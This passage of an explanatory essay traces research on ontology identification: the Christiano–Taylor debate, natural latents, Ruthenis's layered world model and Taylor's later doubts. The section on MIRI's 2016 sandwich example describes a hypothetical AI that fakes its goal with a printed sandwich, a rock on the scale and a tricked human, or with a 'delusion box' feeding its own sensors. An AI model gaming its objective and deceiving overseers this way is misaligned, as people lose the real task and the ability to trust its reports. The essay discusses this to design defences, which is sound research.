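Christiano doubted that adding levels would get very far. He argued that much human knowledge can't be described simply as facts about the world at any level of coarse-graining. Facts about his dog, for example, are in principle logical facts about how the physical data relate to the laws of physics, but people don't represent or understand them that way. He would have found it surprising "in the extreme" if coarse-graining were the only way such beliefs work. He therefore thought that someone who adds levels because a flat model is too simple will soon have to add something else. He concluded that it was better not to start down this path, because he saw no sane place to stop.

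Taylor agreed about coarse-graining and gave her broader definition. The objection is weaker against that definition, though partly because the definition specifies so little. Christiano had also asked whether the plan was to add the missing pieces one by one or to learn something general about beliefs along the way. Taylor said both were reasons for the work. She wanted to know whether it was possible to build an AI with goals about concrete physical things, which she thought required something like multi-level models but maybe not much more. She also wanted to understand more abstract concepts well enough to see whether an AI could do anything useful with them.

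He also objected to working on ontology identification separately. He was more interested in what he called the easy goal inference problem, which is to work out what people want given unlimited data about their behavior. He argued that any solution to that problem would have to deal with differences in ontology anyway, so it didn't matter whether someone solved a special case first. MIRI seemed to him to conclude the opposite, that a problem every solution must address is a reasonable place to start. He acknowledged that both situations are common in computer science and that he had no clear account of when each approach is right.

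Taylor mostly shared Christiano's intuition that a good enough model of human mistakes would also cover mistakes that come from a different ontology. She still thought easy versions of ontology identification would be useful elsewhere, for example in an AI that carries out concrete physical tasks on request. She saw few promising ways to attack goal inference directly. Christiano agreed, but took this as a reason to avoid any approach that depends on goal inference, which he suspected was ill-posed. By then Taylor was already leaning towards methods that avoid ontology identification.

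Taylor remained more hopeful about diamonds. She thought it plausible that a small number of researchers could make useful models for things like diamond maximization within a few years, and asked Christiano whether they disagreed about this. He later said he thought the more important question was when an AI can extend human judgments to situations unlike any it has learned from, and that their difference wasn't really about pessimism over ontology identification.

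This came out of a discussion of autonomy, in which Taylor wanted a more explicit model of people's preference for keeping control of their own lives. She first argued that an AI might fail to learn this preference if its designers used its internal representation of human values and not just its predictions. Christiano replied that the representation would only be used to predict people's preferences in a new domain, so it would be cleaner to talk about transfer to that domain. Taylor agreed and said she had been confused, because a system that correctly learned abstract human preferences would also learn the one for autonomy. But she still wanted an explanation of why this preference would be among the hypotheses the system could consider.

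Carbon-14 is a small case of the same question, since the agent has to extend its judgments about a thousand ordinary stones to a kind of stone it has never seen. A multi-level model gives the agent a place to keep those judgments while its theory of physics changes, and Taylor's test checks this part. The model doesn't determine how the agent should extend its judgments to the new kind of stone.

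Christiano was pessimistic about transfer as well. He expected Taylor to find only bad news unless she first made significant conceptual contributions to AI, and suggested looking for good news anywhere or waiting for the wider AI community to produce some. Taylor's later essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult* gives some support to waiting, because it counts ontology identification among the problems that also make capable AI hard to build, which would give other AI researchers their own reasons to work on it. In *Towards building blocks of ontologies* (2025), Daniel C defends studying it directly, describing it as a bottleneck for a wide variety of alignment problems and arguing that those problems can help researchers work out what a solution must do.

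## When a high-level concept carries over to a new model

The agent in the carbon-14 illustration could still identify and re-examine its thousand stones after it replaced its model of physics. Taylor's proposal depends on many concepts being recoverable like this, but she didn't say under what conditions they would be. Ten years later, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a theorem about when concepts can be recovered in *Natural Latents* (2025).

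### Natural latents

A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. They ask when the first agent can be certain that its latent, Λ, is a function of the other agent's latent, whatever that turns out to be. If it is, anyone who knows the second latent's value can work out the first's.

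Both agents' latents have to explain everything that connects the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Once someone knows Λ, learning X₁ tells them nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. In an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends only the green ones to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures because they appear in both, and someone who knows them learns nothing more about Bob's picture by looking at Alice's.

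Now suppose another observer uses Alice's whole picture as the latent. Her picture also explains everything the pictures share, and the green lines can be read from it. But the green lines can't be translated back into her whole picture, because they don't reveal her purple lines.

The theorem is that the first agent has its guarantee if and only if its latent is natural. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short. Given any value of the second agent's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ, and a quantity that is independent of itself can have only one value, so the second latent determines Λ. For the "only if" part, the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent. The first agent can be sure of a translation from either one only if each observation determines Λ, which is the redundancy condition.

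Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors, measured in bits of uncertainty. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two batches usually have the same majority, and after seeing one batch she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

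### What this gives a diamond maximizer

As an invented example, suppose an agent breaks each of its stones in two and tests how hard each piece is and how it bends light. X₁ and X₂ are the test results for the two pieces. Either piece's results show whether the stone was diamond, so the concept "diamond" satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the two pieces also share a tint and impurities. But the proof uses only the redundancy of the first latent and the mediation of the second. So if a new physics predicts the same test results and explains everything the two pieces have in common, it will determine which stones are diamonds.

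The agent can also find the translation by taking a state of its new model, predicting the test results for one piece, and applying its old test to the prediction. Unlike de Blanc's method, this needs no search, and the new model can have any structure as long as it meets the conditions.

In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), Wentworth suggests that agents have a reason to prefer concepts like this, because it helps an agent to build its goals on representations that will keep working as it learns more. This is very close to Taylor's requirement.

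The main limit is the assumption that both models make the same predictions, since learning new physics normally changes an agent's predictions. Someone who learns that water is H₂O can predict that an electric current will split it into two volumes of hydrogen for each volume of oxygen. This new prediction doesn't by itself violate the assumption, because the models have to agree only about X₁ and X₂. If those are the temperatures at which two cups of water from the same jug freeze, the new chemistry need not change the agent's predictions about them.

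The theorem doesn't apply if the new model corrects the predictions about X₁ and X₂. This happens with de Blanc's agent if X₁ and X₂ are its sensor signals at different times, because adding a fifth location changes when the agent expects to see the right end of the corridor. Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that the two models' predictions about X₁ and X₂ are exactly equal.

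The two models also need a common description of what they predict. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas, which is approximately a natural latent of the detailed states of well-separated chunks of the gas. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent stops describing the world in terms of atoms, so it would have to use something like thermometer readings instead.

Another problem is that the errors are averages. Most of Carol's 0.058 bits comes from coins that are almost fair, for which the majority is itself nearly random. If two versions of a yes-or-no concept disagree at random in one case out of a million, the disagreement adds only about 0.00002 bits. Taylor's worry about ontology mappings was that a powerful search would find the one bad case and bring it about. Once an agent does that, the case is no longer rare, and we can learn little about it from an average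 over the old cases. Even the exact theorem doesn't settle the carbon-14 question, since both definitions of carbon fit the agent's old evidence.

### Ruthenis's layered world model

Thane Ruthenis, another alignment researcher, wants to build something close to the model Taylor described. In *Research Agenda* (2025), he proposes a large world model that people can read, with no agent attached. It would be written in symbols and organized from the top down, so a reader could start with the economy and work down to a company and one of its employees.

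Ruthenis plans to do this by compressing data. At each level, the variables would contain whatever the variables below them have in common, so that no information appears twice. He expects this to be the shortest way to describe the world without losing information. If he is right, a good enough compression program would find the layers by itself when given a large and varied dataset.

The program would measure length in a language people already understand, such as Python. If it needed unfamiliar concepts, it would have to define them in Python first. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definitions would be chains of simple steps that a person could follow. A neural network would be a long definition because each parameter would add to the length. The aim is to avoid the unknown representation from the start. This relies on the universe having this layered structure, which Ruthenis infers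 partly from how people understand complicated things by breaking them into parts.

He divides the work into three problems:

1. **Abstraction-learning** means finding the high-level thing that a set of low-level variables makes up, such as a cell from its molecules. Ruthenis considered the theory well developed.
2. **"Truesight"** means recognizing a known thing when different low-level variables make it up. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a pattern known as a glider moves across the grid and is soon made of entirely different cells. Ruthenis had an idea of how to approach this but hadn't formalized it.
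3. **Dataset assembly** means cutting up raw data so that a program gets many examples of the same structure. He had only preliminary ideas.

Assembling a dataset is necessary because the other two problems depend on each other. A program needs many examples of an abstraction to learn it, but it has to know the abstraction already to recognize those examples.

Taylor's test depends mostly on truesight, since the concept of diamond has to attach to something new when the agent's physics changes. Ruthenis describes high-level abstractions that "reattach" in this way, such as a human mind that moves from neurons to a computer. The theory was furthest along on abstraction-learning, but that part helps Taylor's proposal least because it looks more like coarse-graining, which she thought wouldn't be enough.

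When Ruthenis published the agenda, he had a plan and sketches of how to tackle each problem, but no compression program and no world model. He optimistically guessed that the work would take three to five years. He also offered between $5 and $100 to anyone who found a flaw that changed his mind.

### Do separate learners find the same concepts?

Both projects have a better outlook if different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts anyway. Wentworth and Lorell think this largely happens. They point out that babies can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could refer to. Researchers have also found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can often merge networks into one that works.

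Merging is limited evidence that separately trained networks learn the same concepts, because engineers often merge networks fine-tuned from the same original, which start out with the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell also cite a more relevant 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

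A less ambitious explanation for this convergence is that today's networks learn mostly from text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take. They could all pick up human concepts from this material even if nature didn't favour those concepts over others. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems might have no use for the concept of a chair.

Either explanation is good news for someone who just wants an AI to understand "diamond" as people do, at least while developers keep training on human data. Taylor allowed in *A case for AI alignment being difficult* that this kind of training could bring an AI's concepts closer to ours. But her 2015 test was about what happens to a concept after a discovery, and agreement between learners doesn't show that. Eighteenth-century chemists widely agreed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, but their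 successors dropped the concept.

### A goal about a sandwich

In 2016 Taylor returned to goals about physical things, this time with machine learning. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a research agenda she had written with Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on it. One of the agenda's eight problems was "generalizable environmental goals", or how to build a system that pursues goals about the state of the world rather than its sensor data. MIRI connected this problem with ontology identification.

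The example in Taylor and colleagues (2016) is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. A camera and a scale provide data, and a person presses a button when there is food. The system has learned a detailed model of the world, and the designers want a utility function on the states of that model. They place a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and record which state, G, it thinks the world is in. Then they look for a function r that summarizes each state s as a short list of numbers, and score states by how close they are to G:

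U(s) = −‖r(s) − r(G)‖.

The result depends on r, which Taylor and her co-authors suggest choosing so that the summary predicts future observations well. Suppose the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button. The current readings are the same as for a real sandwich, but the system would see the paper if it moved the camera. Since the two states can lead to different future observations, r would probably keep them apart.

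That doesn't work against a "delusion box", a virtual world that the system builds and connects to its own sensors. The box can produce exactly what the system would observe with a real sandwich, whatever the system does next. Taylor and her co-authors therefore suggest also looking at the past. Just before it connects the box, the system can still observe that there is no sandwich, so r should place that moment far from a real sandwich. If r can change only slightly from one moment to the next, the state inside the box must also be far from a real sandwich. For example, if the earlier moment is 10 units away and r can move at most 1 unit per step, the state one step later, inside the box, is at least 9 units away.

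They thought the idea was worth exploring but hadn't formalized it. One difficulty is that an honest delivery also has to cover those 10 units. The rule would have to allow a change of that size if it happened in enough small steps, but then it might also allow a system to enter its virtual world gradually. The agent with the broken stones has a related weakness, because its translation applies the old test to predicted test results and so would count a perfect forgery as a diamond.

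The agenda also dealt with cases like carbon-14, in which the training examples don't settle whether something belongs to a concept. In a 2016 talk that she wrote up as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor described a classifier trained only on house cats and dogs, which can't determine from these examples whether a wild cat is a cat. In KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a system keeps several models that have done well on past examples. If their answers to a new example differ by more than a set amount, the system asks a person.

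An agent that was considering both definitions of carbon would therefore ask about carbon-14. But the method assumes that the true model is among the candidates. Taylor thought this was unrealistic because a true model of the universe would be too large to fit in an agent's head. An agent that doesn't know about neutrons has only one definition of carbon, so it would see no disagreement and wouldn't ask.

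### Taylor's doubts about separating values from ontology

Taylor was hopeful about diamond maximization in 2015. By the end of 2023, in *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, she was looking at ways around the translation problem. One was to enhance humans, who would have less to translate because their minds would still be similar to ours. A commenter on the essay replied that an AI would probably learn its utility function from latents in its own model, and could then represent any goal that people can put into words. This would help with the unknown representation, but the AI would still have to keep track of the goal when it replaced those latents.

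She went further in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), which is mainly a criticism of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky's strong version of that thesis says that making an intelligent agent pursue a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Taylor argued that an agent's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, though agents don't all end up with the same values. One of her reasons was that more intelligent agents move to more realistic ontologies, and she knew of no satisfactory way to carry the old utility function over. She had looked at the problem for a while and wasn't convinced that one existed, but said she would change her mind if someone found one.

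So by September 2024 she no longer expected to separate an agent's values cleanly from the ontology they are stated in. In the comments, she said she thought it was impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people already have. She recommended thinking about modest increases in intelligence instead, and not expecting one's preferences to last through many changes of ontology.

She also explained there that in an ideal translation, the new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail. In the history of physics, however, new theories have sometimes contradicted old ones, as relativity contradicts Newtonian mechanics. Taylor compared this to someone who believes a house has fewer rooms than it really does and is wrong about how they connect. Lining up the two floor plans requires warping them. De Blanc's corridor with an extra location is a small example, and his formula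 is one way to measure and minimize the warping. Taylor objected that rationality doesn't favour one such measure over another, so the choice looks more like a preference.

Wei Dai, whose *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) discusses the same problem in people, wasn't persuaded. He thought there might be a general algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other, and he called Taylor's failure to find a solution "very weak evidence for the problem being actually unsolvable". She asked him to let her know if he found one.

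Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents, published a year later, partly answers Taylor. If a concept meets their conditions exactly, the new model determines it without any warping, even if the rest of the two ontologies don't line up, so there is no measure to choose. However, their examples are things like gases, coins and dice, and it is much less clear that a concept such as autonomy would qualify. Most real concepts would also meet the conditions only approximately, and then the choice of measure matters again. Wentworth and Lorell count errors in bits, so a bit of uncertainty about whether a stone is a diamond counts as much as a bit about whether a person is free.
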